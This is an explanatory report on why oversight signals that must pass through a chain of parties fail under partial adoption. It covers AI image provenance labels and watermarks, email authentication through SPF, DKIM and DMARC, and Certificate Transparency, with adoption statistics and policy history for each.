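# Partial adoption of AI oversight systems that need every party in the chain

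## Why one missing party can defeat an oversight system

Many proposals for overseeing artificial intelligence depend on information that one organisation produces and another checks. The operator of an image generator attaches a label to each picture, and a social platform reads it. A developer reports how much processing power a training run used, and a regulator compares it with a legal threshold. Firms whose AI agents work on each other's systems keep logs that an investigator can later combine. Older internet and telephone systems work the same way. Mail servers check signatures on email, browsers check public records of website certificates, and phone carriers pass on signed statements about who is calling. Each label, signature, log entry or report is a signal that has to pass from its maker to its checker, often through other companies, and one company that does nothing can be enough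 to stop it.

### The path of one image

Suppose someone makes a picture of a flooded city with an AI image generator, crops it in an editing program and posts it on a social platform, where a stranger sees it. The generator's operator may use a standard called C2PA to attach content credentials, which are signed metadata about the file's origin and edits. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that altering the metadata breaks the signature. The signature does not stop anyone from deleting the metadata.

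For the stranger to learn where the picture came from, the generator has to write the credentials, and the editing program has to keep them and add a record of the crop. If the program exports a plain copy, the credentials are lost. The platform has to preserve the metadata while it resizes and recompresses the file, then check the signature and show the result. The stranger has to see the notice and understand it. The damage is the same whether an editing program discards the metadata by default or a forger strips it on purpose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the ordinary operations that can destroy the metadata.

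A holdout is a party that the system needs but that does not take part, whether from choice, cost, inability or neglect. The editing program and the platform are also intermediaries, because they stand between the party that makes the signal and the person who relies on it, as a forwarding mail server or a phone carrier does. Coverage is the share of relevant items whose signal reaches the checker intact. The coverage gap is the remaining items, together with the reason they are left out.

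When a signal is missing, the checker can accept the item anyway (fail open) or reject it (fail closed). A platform that publishes unlabelled pictures like any others fails open. The choice matters most when the checker is a gatekeeper, such as a browser maker or large mailbox provider, that many others must pass through and that can refuse items lacking the signal. Other parties publish a record or produce a log, but nobody refuses items or otherwise acts on it. This monitoring-only adoption raises the participation figures without changing anything else.

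### Coverage along a chain

If a chain has n parties and each takes part independently with probability p, the signal reaches the checker only when all of them take part. Coverage, the share of items that arrive with the signal, is therefore pⁿ. With five parties at 90%, coverage is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Each party can truthfully report 90% adoption while about two in five items reach the checker without the signal. For 90% coverage, each of the five would have to take part about 98% of the time. If the rates differ, coverage is their product, which can never exceed the lowest rate.

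Real parties' failures are not independent. If all five parties fail on the same 10% of items, coverage is 90%; if each fails on a different 10%, coverage drops to 50%. Where coverage falls in this range depends on luck and industry structure. Worse, people with something to hide can look for the gap and send their items through it. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, an Internet Architecture Board document, describes the general pattern, in which an attacker can pick the weaker protocol while an old and a new one coexist, or force its use by pretending not to understand the stronger one.

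Suppose a chain has 59% coverage and 20 of every 1,000 images are deceptive. If the makers of ten deceptive images use a route without marking and the other ten images are covered at the usual rate, coverage of the deceptive images is about 30%. If the makers of all twenty use such a route, it is zero. Overall coverage only falls to about 58% in either case, so a published coverage figure can look respectable while the system misses most or all of the deceptive images.

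American tax data show how problems can concentrate where an oversight signal is missing. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, taxpayers report wages, which employers also report to the government, with 99% accuracy. For income that third parties report little or not at all, such as some rents and the earnings of some sole proprietors, the net misreporting rate is about 55%. The comparison with AI oversight is loose, because few people become landlords to avoid third-party reporting, and because employers also withhold tax from wages, which the IRS associates with higher compliance than third-party reporting alone. Still, an official who looked only at income with third-party reports would see almost no misreporting.

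### Reading a missing signal

If a set of 200 images contains 100 genuine photographs and 100 AI-made images, and 30% of the AI-made images arrive marked, then 70 of the 170 unmarked images are AI-made. Finding no mark on an image lowers the probability that it is AI-made from 0.50 to 0.41. If 95% of the AI-made images arrive marked, 5 of the 105 unmarked images are AI-made, and the probability falls to 0.05. In general, if a is the share of images that are AI-made and c is the share of those that arrive marked, an unmarked image is AI-made with probability a(1 − c)/(1 − ac), provided that no genuine photograph carries a false mark.

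| Share of AI images that arrive marked | Probability that an unmarked image is AI-made |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.41 |
| 67% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.05 |

The top row is close to real conditions. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI images and videos to five large platforms in 2025, and the platforms labelled 169 of them. In its second audit, in 2026, the two best performers, LinkedIn and Pinterest, labelled 67%. Even at that rate, if half of all pictures were AI-made, one in four unlabelled pictures would be AI-made.

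The bottom row also needs care because it applies to a picture drawn at random, while a journalist usually wants to know about a picture that somebody had a reason to fake. If the people who make such fakes avoid marking altogether, c is zero for that group, and a missing mark gives the journalist no new information, even with overall coverage at 95%. OpenAI's public checker draws no firm conclusion when it finds neither metadata nor a watermark (a hidden pattern in the content itself), and OpenAI tells developers to treat a "not detected" result as absence of evidence, not as proof that a person made the content. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise treats content credentials as evidence when present but their absence as inconclusive.

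Failing closed, which here means rejecting all unmarked content, works badly for AI content labels because genuine photographs have no mark either. Suppose a platform that rejects every unmarked picture receives 100 genuine photographs and 100 AI images. If 30% of the AI images are marked, the platform rejects all 100 photographs to stop 70 unmarked AI images. If 95% are marked, it rejects the same 100 photographs to stop only five. Better marking of AI images therefore makes the policy harder to justify. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a checker can treat a missing mark as suspicious only if provenance tools cover all content, synthetic or not. Email signatures are easier to enforce because honest senders sign their mail, so a mailbox provider can start refusing unsigned mail once nearly all of them do.

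People still draw conclusions from a missing label. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts each, half of them with AI-made or AI-altered pictures. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures. The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled pictures by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised that of unlabelled pictures by about 0.02. Some gain is reasonable, because six of the nine unlabelled posts were authentic, compared with six of all twelve. The danger is that unlabelled fakes could gain too. The rise was statistically clear only for authentic pictures, and the sample was too small to settle whether the effect differs for fakes.

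Other studies leave the size of the effect uncertain. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 respondents across two experiments, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, but *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found a side effect that would remain even if all AI content were labelled. Participants who saw labelled AI images were more likely to believe misleading claims presented with human-made pictures, which AI labels would not flag.

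### Four sources of gaps

In the image example, every failure leaves the viewer with an unlabeled picture, but the failures have different causes and need different repairs.

Sometimes a generator never labels its output, so even a diligent platform has no label to find. In its second audit, Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding content credentials to pictures and videos from its meta.ai generator, although Meta sits on the steering committee of the coalition behind the standard. People who want to deceive can also choose generators that don't label their output.

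A signal can also be lost in transit. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) tested 200 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 model that users had posted on X in late April 2026. None still had its C2PA metadata, because X removes metadata on upload. OpenAI's detector found a SynthID watermark, the type that Google DeepMind developed, in 36 of the 200 (18%). None of the 145 pictures posted before 25 April had the watermark, and 36 of the 55 posted from that day on did, so OpenAI had evidently switched it on partway through the week. Most of the pictures without a watermark had therefore never had one, and the 18% figure doesn't measure the watermark's durability. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight major platforms, all eight stripped its metadata marker.

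In other cases the signal arrives and nobody checks it. The public tool that OpenAI released in May 2026 works on files that a user uploads, so someone scrolling through a feed would not use it. At launch it covered only content from OpenAI's own products, so a user who uploaded another company's picture would learn nothing.

Lastly, a party may check the signal but not act on it. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes keep it for internal purposes and show users nothing. This monitoring-only adoption would count as success in a survey of whether platforms read the standard. YouTube did slightly better in The Washington Post's test. It was the only platform to add a notice, but it put the notice in the clip's description, where few viewers would find it.

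An audit that counts labels combines all these failures. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 test images in the second audit, but that total alone is not enough to tell how much of the shortfall came from generators and how much from Instagram. The difference matters for policy because a rule that makes platforms display labels will not help with pictures that never had one.

### Why parties hold out

Some holdouts are hostile, but many stay out because adopting would cost them more than they would gain. Thaler observes that a new protocol spreads most easily when each party that bears the costs also receives benefits. In the labelling example, the platform pays to preserve metadata, check signatures and design notices, but most of the benefit goes to viewers and to people whom a fake would have harmed. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* treats a system's reliability as a public good,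 which voluntary effort tends to undersupply because individuals can leave the work to others. A label that every party must carry is close to one of Varian's cases, the weakest link, in which reliability depends on the smallest effort anyone makes.

Waiting can look sensible because a party achieves little by joining before the others. If the other four parties in a five-party chain each take part 90% of the time, the fifth raises coverage on its own route from zero to 66% by joining. If the other four each take part 50% of the time, the same expense raises coverage to only 6%. Thaler notes that parties naturally have an incentive to delay when benefits exceed costs only after many others have joined, and if everyone delays, the low early coverage never improves. *SynthID-Image* (2025), the paper on Google's image watermark, similarly concludes that the watermark has to join a set of tools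 that all major players adopt, and that someone must also show the results to the public.

Taking part may also put a company at a commercial disadvantage. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels made respondents less willing to share posts, including posts whose claims were true. A platform that depends on sharing would lose some of it to rivals that label less. But *It Works When It Works* found that labels had no effect on how much people said they would engage, and neither result comes from behaviour on a live platform.

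Thaler lists several ways to change the incentives to adopt, among them tax breaks, free software and regulation that penalises staying out. Where competitors fear losing customers to one another, a facilitator can get them to move at the same time, as the Internet Society did for the launch of IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. California has chosen regulation for content labels. From January 2027, as Young and colleagues describe, large platforms there must detect provenance data that follows a recognised standard, keep it where technically feasible and show users what it reveals. A gatekeeper can achieve something similar without a law by refusing items that lack the signal, which puts holdouts at a disadvantage.

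## Email authentication: wide adoption, weak enforcement

Anyone who runs a mail server can put any address on a message's From line. Three checks, known as SPF, DKIM and DMARC, help a receiving server test whether a message comes from the domain it names (the part of the address after the @ sign). Email makes a good first case because it has gatekeepers. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft run so many mailboxes that few businesses can risk having their mail refused there. All three companies now require large senders to adopt the checks, and adoption has jumped. But they also accept a setting under which a domain's owner asks receivers to take no action against forged mail, and a large share of owners have not moved beyond it.

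### One message from a bank

Suppose a bank that owns the domain bank.example wants to email a customer. It first publishes records for all three checks in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names.

A domain's SPF (Sender Policy Framework) record lists the servers that may send mail for it. When a server connects to the recipient's mailbox provider, it first gives a return address, which the recipient rarely sees. The provider looks up the SPF record for that address's domain and checks whether the connecting server is on the list.

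To use DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the bank publishes a public key. Its mail server signs the message body and some header lines with the matching private key, and names the signing domain in the signature. The provider fetches the public key and verifies the signature. This check fails if anyone has changed the signed text.

Neither check covers the address that the customer reads. A fraudster who owns crook.example can publish an SPF record for it, sign messages with its key and pass both checks, while the From line shows bank.example. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) prevents this by requiring the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the domain on the From line, which is called alignment. Under the usual relaxed setting, mail.bank.example matches bank.example because both belong to one organisation, while the strict setting requires identical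 names. A message passes DMARC if either check passes with an aligned domain. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), published as RFC 9989, is the current standard.

In the DMARC record, the bank also states a policy for messages that fail. With "none", it expresses no preference. With "quarantine", it asks providers to treat failing messages as suspicious, which usually means sending them to the spam folder. With "reject", it tells providers that these messages are not entitled to use the domain, so they can refuse them. These policies are requests, and the provider makes the final decision. Providers do not apply DMARC to domains without a DMARC record, so the system fails open for those domains.

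The bank can add an address for aggregate reports. Mailbox providers usually send these summaries daily, showing which servers sent mail under the bank's name and whether that mail passed authentication.

Even a perfect DMARC system would stop only forgeries of the exact domain. A fraudster who registers a lookalike such as bank-example.com can publish valid records for it and pass every check.

### Forwarders and mailing lists

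The customer may have given the bank an alumni address, which a university forwards to the customer's real mailbox. The message then arrives from the university's server, which is not on the bank's list, and SPF fails. If the bank signed the message with DKIM, the signature normally survives because the university has not altered the text, and the message still passes DMARC. Many domains, however, use SPF without DKIM. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026), a scan of 5.5 million domains by a company that sells DMARC monitoring, found SPF but no DKIM key on 43% of domains with DMARC records. The true share is probably lower, since the scanner tried only six common key names.

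Mailing lists do more damage. If a bank employee posts to a discussion list, the list's software may add a tag to the subject line and a footer to the body before sending the post to subscribers. These edits break the bank's signature. SPF can still pass, but only for the list's domain, which does not align with the bank's. The genuine message therefore fails DMARC even though everyone who handled it acted honestly.

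In April 2014 Yahoo changed the policy for yahoo.com to reject because spammers were forging its users' addresses. Other providers honoured the request and began refusing posts that Yahoo users had sent to mailing lists. As Herr and Levine explain, list software can treat repeated refusals as a sign that a subscriber's address no longer works, and cancel the subscription. Posts by Yahoo users could therefore get subscribers at other providers, such as Gmail, removed from a list.

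List operators adapted by rewriting the From line. Some replace the author's address with the list's own. Others turn bob@example.com into something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. The message would again count as a DMARC success, but only because DMARC now checks the list's domain, so the pass no longer assures the subscriber that Bob's domain authorised the message.

A protocol called ARC (Authenticated Received Chain) offered a fix that didn't change the From line. Each participating forwarder records the message's SPF, DKIM and DMARC results on arrival, signs that record and passes it on. The final provider can then tell that the message was genuine before the list edited it. But this requires the forwarder to write the record and the provider to read it. The provider must also trust the forwarder, because a dishonest one could vouch for a forgery.

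ARC never got that participation. *Weak Links in Authentication Chains* (2020) found ARC at only three of the email services it tested, Gmail, Office 365 and Zoho. Zoho also made a mistake that undermined ARC, recording a DMARC pass when Gmail automatically forwarded a forged message to a Zoho mailbox. Herr and Levine write that as of May 2026 neither ARC nor any other way for lists to avoid the rewriting has come into wide use.

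### The rules for bulk senders

Voluntary adoption was slow. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) put DMARC adoption at 4.6% and concluded that DMARC needed outside incentives to reach critical mass. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found a DMARC record on only 3% of the domain names it scanned, and about half of those records had a policy of "none".

In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication on mail sent to Gmail. Kumaran (2023) reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching users then fell by 75%. The same post announced stricter rules from February 2024 for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Yahoo adopted similar rules at the same time.

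Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires bulk senders to authenticate their mail with both SPF and DKIM, align at least one of them with the From line, and publish a DMARC record, though a policy of "none" is enough. It also sets rules on spam complaints and unsubscribe links. A domain that reaches the bulk-sender threshold once keeps that status permanently, even if it later sends less mail. Google exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from the alignment rule, so senders avoid the failures that Yahoo's policy caused in 2014.

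Google's penalties show that it puts SPF, DKIM and alignment ahead of DMARC. Google may send mail that lacks SPF or DKIM, or that does not align, to spam, or reject it temporarily or permanently. For a missing DMARC record, the penalty table lists only the loss of delivery support. The same page lists a temporary error code for a missing record, which slows the sender's mail, but no matching code for a permanent block. In an earlier version of its timetable, Google also put off enforcing the DMARC requirement until at least June 2024.

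Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 with rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com. According to Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, mail that breaks these rules goes to the junk folder, and Microsoft may reject it if the sender does not fix the problem. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* specifies that both SPF and DKIM must pass. In November 2025, Gmail began to increase temporary and permanent rejections of mail that breaks its own rules.

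Stricter checking also blocks some legitimate email. Hager and Petrlic (2026) studied messages that met every requirement and still bounced, and traced the bounces to failures in the DNS servers that hold the records. When a DNS lookup fails, the DMARC standard lets providers either deliver the message anyway or temporarily reject it so that the sender tries again.

### What the rules changed

In October 2024 Google told Forbes that Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relays these figures. If the percentage and the total cover the same period, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. Google had an interest in showing that its rules worked, and outsiders cannot count the mail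 that reaches Gmail. Still, the reported drop is very large, and the figures count messages, which matter more to users than the number of domains with an authentication record.

The effect on fraud is much less clear. *Google & Yahoo's Bulk Sender Mandate* (Slavin) lists a 35% drop in holiday-season phishing among the results of the rules. But Google's own account, *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024), credits the 35% drop to new Gmail security features and describes new AI models that detect spam and scams. Spammers can also authenticate their own domains as easily as anyone else. Slavin cites a finding by the internet company Cloudflare that 89% of the messages it blocked as spam carried correct SPF, DKIM or DMARC information.

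Red Sift's *Where are we now?* (2024) reported nearly 800,000 additional DMARC records within a month of the rules taking effect. EasyDMARC (2026) found records for 937,931 of the 1.8 million most popular domains in early 2026, or 52.1%, up from 47.7% in 2025. Only 411,935 of the domains with records enforce DMARC, with a policy of quarantine or reject. The other 526,000 or so publish a record that specifies no action for failing mail.

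Nearly all the recent counts come from companies that sell DMARC services and gain customers when the gap between adoption and enforcement looks wide. The counts also cover very different groups of domains. *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* (Chenard, 2026) used the 100,000 top-ranked web domains, while Valimail (2026) reported on domains it tracks itself.

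| Sample | Domains with a DMARC record | Domains that enforce | Share of records that enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMARCguard, 5.5 million ranked domains | 30.4% | 12.8% | 42% |
| EasyDMARC, top 1.8 million | 52.1% | 22.9% | 44% |
| Valimail, domains it tracks | 78% | 42% | 54% |
| Chenard, 99,300 of the top 100,000 | 58.1% | 37.2% | 64% |

Popular sites adopt DMARC more often than obscure ones, so samples that include more obscure sites give lower adoption figures. Azad (2026), writing for DMARCguard, compares published figures ranging from about 15%, in a Red Sift crawl of 73.3 million domains, to 95% among the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The 3% figure from 2022 and DMARCguard's 30.4% also come from different samples, so they do not show tenfold growth in four years. Because many domains send little or no mail, none of these percentages measures the share of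 messages that DMARC protects.

### Why so many domains stop at none

Bulk senders can satisfy the DMARC part of Google's, Yahoo's and Microsoft's rules by publishing a record with a policy of none, as Azad shows by quoting the requirements. A stricter policy brings the sender no further benefit under those rules.

A reject policy can also block a company's own mail if any of the systems that send it fails to align. These may include a payroll service, a newsletter platform, a help desk and a forgotten server in a branch office. SPF can also fail because checking a record may take at most ten DNS lookups, and each outside service can use one or more. DMARCguard found that 4.8% of domains with SPF exceed this limit, which makes the SPF check return an error. The domain owner suffers the consequences of such mistakes, while much of the benefit of blocking forgeries goes to the people who would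 have received them.

Gmail can refuse unaligned bulk mail whatever the domain owner's policy is, even if it is none. But a forger can send fake notices in the bank's name to a small company that runs its own mail server and has no such rule. The bank's policy is none, and under the DMARC standard that policy must not change how the server handles mail. The gatekeepers' rules therefore protect their own users better than they protect everyone else.

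Data from American government domains suggest that a stricter requirement can produce more enforcement. A 2017 directive, BOD 18-01, required federal agencies to adopt a reject policy. In DMARCguard's scan, 33% of .gov domains had one, compared with 18% of .edu domains and 6% of all domains, even though more .edu domains than .gov domains had a DMARC record (84% against 76%). The comparison is rough because many .gov domains belong to state and local governments, which the directive does not bind, and because universities have a good reason to avoid reject policies, since they forward so much alumni mail.

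A check that nobody enforces can also become less reliable over time. Herr and Levine note that many owners published lists covering enormous ranges of network addresses because receivers were lax about SPF for years. A list that was too long caused owners no trouble, while one that was too short might have lost them mail. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) demonstrated in a case study that such broad lists make forgery easier. A forger who can send from an address inside the range may pass SPF in the bank's name. The message then passes DMARC, even under a policy of reject, because the SPF pass aligns.

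### Whether reports make up for weak policies

Domain owners have some good reasons to publish a DMARC record with a policy of none. Herr and Levine recommend starting there, because aggregate reports reveal the forgotten servers and outside services that an owner has to fix before it can safely enforce. They warn that this may take many months. APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) adds that reports help owners detect spoofing. The record also has some value to mailbox providers, because they can safely tie a message that passes DMARC to the domain's reputation, whatever policy the owner has chosen.

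All but the last of these benefits depend on the owner receiving reports, and many owners never ask for them. In DMARCguard's scan, 46.5% of DMARC records had no address for aggregate reports, compared with 20.7% among Chenard's more popular domains. An expert quoted by Robert Lemos in Dark Reading said that an owner with a policy of none and no reports can see nothing and fix nothing. Herr and Levine use the term "monitoring mode" only for domains whose owners receive reports and use them to correct their mail.

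Valimail blames the rush to comply, and found that most email marketers had published a record with no reporting address. EasyDMARC's figures are more encouraging. About 553,000 of its domains request reports, and around 9% of domains both enforce and request them. If that 9% refers to all 1.8 million domains, roughly three quarters of the records set to none request reports, but some 250,000 domains enforce without receiving reports that would show when their own mail is blocked.

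DMARC reports are easier to request than to use. Google's *About DMARC reports* warns that the raw files are hard to read and can number in the hundreds each day, and recommends paying a specialist service. Mailbox providers do not have to send reports, and *You've Got Report* (Ashiq, Li and colleagues, 2023) found several kinds of misconfiguration in the reporting system.

A better test is whether owners who start at none later move to a stricter policy. Azad cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reports that most organisations can do so after six to eight weeks. But Slavin quotes the DMARC company dmarcian, which said in November 2024, nine months after the rules began, that the vast majority of domains from the surge were still at none. Later trends are mixed. Valimail saw the enforcing share of its domains rise from 35% to 42% during 2025. Artem Berezin, writing for the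 Internet Society, found that 46.9% of 458,467 domains with DMARC records had an enforcing policy, down 0.44 percentage points in thirty days.

A falling share of domains that enforce does not prove that owners are stuck, since new adopters who start at "none" lower the share even while older adopters move up. A study that followed the same domains from early 2024 onward would show whether owners move up better than these snapshots do. For now, the evidence supports "none" as a stage for owners who read their reports, but gives little reason to expect that a rule accepting "none" will lead the others to move beyond it.

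### What RFC 9989 changed

The previous DMARC specification, from 2015, had only informational status and did not come from the working groups of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets internet standards. RFC 9989 replaced it in May 2026 as a proposed standard with IETF consensus. Receivers now work out which domains belong to one organisation by querying DNS step by step, with at most eight queries, instead of relying on an outside list of domain suffixes. Domain owners can no longer ask receivers to apply a policy to only a percentage of failing messages, but they can mark a policy as a test, which asks receivers to treat "reject" as "quarantine" and "quarantine" as "none".

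Herr and Levine say that domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish a DMARC policy of reject. An owner who still wants to do so should first use none for at least a month, then quarantine for just as long, and compare the results. A domain with a reject policy must also sign its mail with DKIM, since SPF alone fails when someone forwards a message.

The standard says receivers must not refuse a message solely because the domain's policy is reject. They must weigh other evidence, such as the domain's usual sending patterns or the message's content, and if they have none, they must treat the authentication failure as if the policy were quarantine. The rule exists because honest forwarders and mailing lists remove the authentication signal every day.

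Under the standard's advice, a company whose staff post to mailing lists may do better to stay at quarantine, although vendors often present reject as the final goal for every domain. A bank domain that sends only account notices, all of them signed, has a much better case for reject. The 6% of domains at reject in DMARCguard's scan therefore understates how many have reached a sensible policy, and the 12.8% that enforce in some form is a fairer measure.

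Herr and Levine doubt that their advice will change much. They write that few receivers make any allowance for forwarded or list mail, and that few organisations consider how a strict policy affects it. When a mailing list leaves the author's address intact, reject policies still cause posts to bounce, so list operators keep rewriting the From line.

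## Certificate Transparency: a gap closed by browsers

When a customer opens bank.example, the bank's server sends the browser a certificate, a signed file that ties the domain name to the server's public key. The browser accepts the certificate if a certificate authority it trusts has signed it. Authorities can usually issue certificates for any site, so the bank's customers depend on all of them, including ones the bank has never dealt with. For years the bank had no reliable way to learn that an authority had issued a certificate in its name.

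In August 2011, attackers used a fraudulent certificate for google.com to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. The certificate came from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Laurie writes in *Certificate Transparency* that DigiNotar had known of a breach for more than a month, and that later analysis found at least 531 fraudulent certificates. The full number may never be known, because DigiNotar lacked records of some of them.

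Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs that anyone can search for newly issued certificates. Browser makers later began to refuse certificates that lacked evidence of logging, and a public website's certificate now needs that evidence to work in Chrome, Safari, Edge or the desktop version of Firefox. This requirement is much stricter than the DMARC policy of "none" that mailbox providers accept from bulk senders.

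### How a certificate gets into the logs

*Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (Ayer, 2025) describes what happens when the bank orders a new certificate. The authority writes a precertificate containing the details of the certificate it intends to issue, and submits it to several public logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, a receipt that commits the log's operator to publishing the entry. The authority embeds these timestamps in the final certificate and gives it to the bank. When a customer's browser receives the certificate, it checks the timestamps and shows an error page if too few come from logs it recognises.

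Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs if a certificate lasts up to 180 days, and from three if it lasts longer. At least two operators must run those logs, so an authority cannot hide a certificate with the help of just one operator.

The logs are append-only. Each stores its entries in a Merkle tree, which condenses them into one short fingerprint that changes if an old entry is altered or deleted. Anyone can request proof that a log contains a certain certificate, or that its current version still includes everything in an earlier one.

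An authority can still issue a bad certificate, but the bank, or a monitoring service it uses, can find the certificate in the logs and ask the authority to revoke it. Browser makers can also stop trusting an authority that misbehaves.

### Why website owners had nothing to do

The bank's web server is an intermediary in this chain, but it cannot easily lose the timestamps. They are part of the certificate the authority signed, so removing them would invalidate it. Content credentials lack this protection, because a picture still opens normally after someone deletes its metadata.

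Embedding also meant that millions of website owners did not have to change anything. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) counts this among the main reasons for CT's success. The authorities, a few hundred organisations at most, did the work instead, and each one that changed its systems covered all its customers. A server can also send timestamps separately when a browser connects, and in early 2018 about 48% of the timestamps that Chrome received arrived this way. Most of these came from a few large organisations, such as the content delivery networks that serve websites for their owners, so here too one company did the work for many sites.

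Stark and colleagues contrast CT with HTTP Public Key Pinning, another defence against bad certificates. Pinning let a site tell browsers to accept only certain keys, but each site owner had to set it up, and mistakes were easy to make. Very few sites adopted it, and Google decided to remove it from Chrome.

### From one class of certificates to all of them

Google began with extended-validation certificates, for which authorities make extra checks on the owner's identity. Chrome displayed the owner's legal name next to the site's address, but from early 2015 it did so only if the certificate met the CT policy. Google had announced this plan in September 2013, but Stark and colleagues found that most authorities started embedding timestamps only in the month before the deadline. The penalty was mild, and a few authorities ignored it. Between January 2015 and July 2018, Verizon Cybertrust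 Security issued 8,556 of these certificates, and 8,550 of them had no embedded timestamps.

In the autumn of 2015, Google learned that Symantec, a major certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec investigated and admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi reported in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) that Google then found several more questionable certificates using only the CT logs "and a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

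Google responded by requiring Symantec to support CT for every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016. If Symantec didn't comply, Chrome users might see warnings on its customers' sites. Sleevi argued that the problem might have been discovered sooner if Symantec had already been logging its ordinary certificates.

The requirement for all new public certificates took longer. *Announcement* (Sleevi, 2016) set October 2017 as the start date, but *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* (Sleevi, 2017) postponed it "to better support other browsers". The final rule covered certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Chrome and CT Day in London* (O'Brien, 2018) announced that Chrome 68 would show a full-page warning for any that did not comply. Older certificates kept working, which avoided breaking many sites but temporarily allowed an authority to evade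 the rule by backdating a certificate.

Apple announced a similar requirement for certificates issued after October 2018. Firefox followed more than six years later, with version 135 on 4 February 2025 (Keeler 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*). Keeler told website operators that sites that worked in Chrome and Safari should also work in Firefox.

One large browser was therefore enough to change how honest authorities behaved, because few website owners would accept a certificate that failed in Chrome. But until 2025, an attacker with an unlogged certificate from a trusted authority could still use it against Firefox users.

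### Adoption and breakage in 2018

Stark and colleagues studied the rollout using Chrome usage statistics, more detailed error reports that some users agreed to share, and records from Google's web crawler. They also read 75 threads about CT errors in Chrome's help forum. In the week ending 1 February 2018, before the general requirement began, 63.2% of Chrome's secure connections complied with the browser's CT policy.

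The crawler records suggest why. For each of three lists of websites, the table gives the share of secure sites that complied and the share of compliant sites in each of four groups. Some sites belong to more than one group.

| List of websites | Secure sites that complied | Extended validation | Symantec | Cloudflare | GlobalSign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa top 10,000 | 54.0% | 13.4% | 26.8% | 42.4% | 10.3% |
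| Chrome User Experience Report, 1.9 million sites | 36.0% | 15.8% | 37.7% | 26.6% | 12.3% |
| HTTP Archive, 459,000 sites | 43.2% | 15.9% | 30.8% | 42.5% | 9.4% |

Chrome already required timestamps for new Symantec certificates, and it displayed the owner's name for extended-validation certificates only if they had timestamps. GlobalSign, another certificate authority, had started embedding timestamps in all its certificates before the 2018 deadline. Cloudflare, a content delivery network, logged every certificate it served, although no browser required this for most of them.

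The general requirement broke few connections. In the week ending 2 September 2018, it applied to 42.6% of connections and 99.5% of those complied, so failures affected about 0.2% of all connections. The Symantec stage in 2016 had more problems at first. Symantec let customers hide full domain names from the logs. This option was meant for private internal sites, but several popular public sites selected it by accident, and Chrome rejected these sites' timestamps. CT errors fell from 1.2% of all certificate errors in early September 2016 to 0.3% by mid-October. If Chrome had imposed the rule on every authority at once, similar mistakes could have affected many more people.

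When a warning did appear, people often ignored it. Chrome users clicked through 49.0% of CT warnings in that September 2018 week, compared with 28.2% of all bypassable certificate warnings. Eight of the ten sites that caused the most CT errors were government sites. In 19% of the forum threads, someone noted that the site worked in another browser, and one user had downloaded a different browser and was starting to like it. A gatekeeper that blocks too many legitimate sites can thus lose users and teach the rest to ignore its warnings.

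Six of the study's eight authors worked at Google and one at Cloudflare, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurements that rely on Chrome's internal data. But the study reports much that was unflattering to CT, including the bypass rates and a Chrome bug that produced false warnings.

### Checking that logs keep their promises

A valid timestamp proves only that a log operator promised to publish a certificate, not that it did so. Stark and Thompson (2020), in *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, explain that Chrome had been checking only the timestamp's signature. An attacker with control of a certificate authority and help from two log operators could therefore get valid timestamps for a fake bank.example certificate that never appeared in any log. As an early safeguard, Google required every certificate to have a timestamp from one of Google's own logs.

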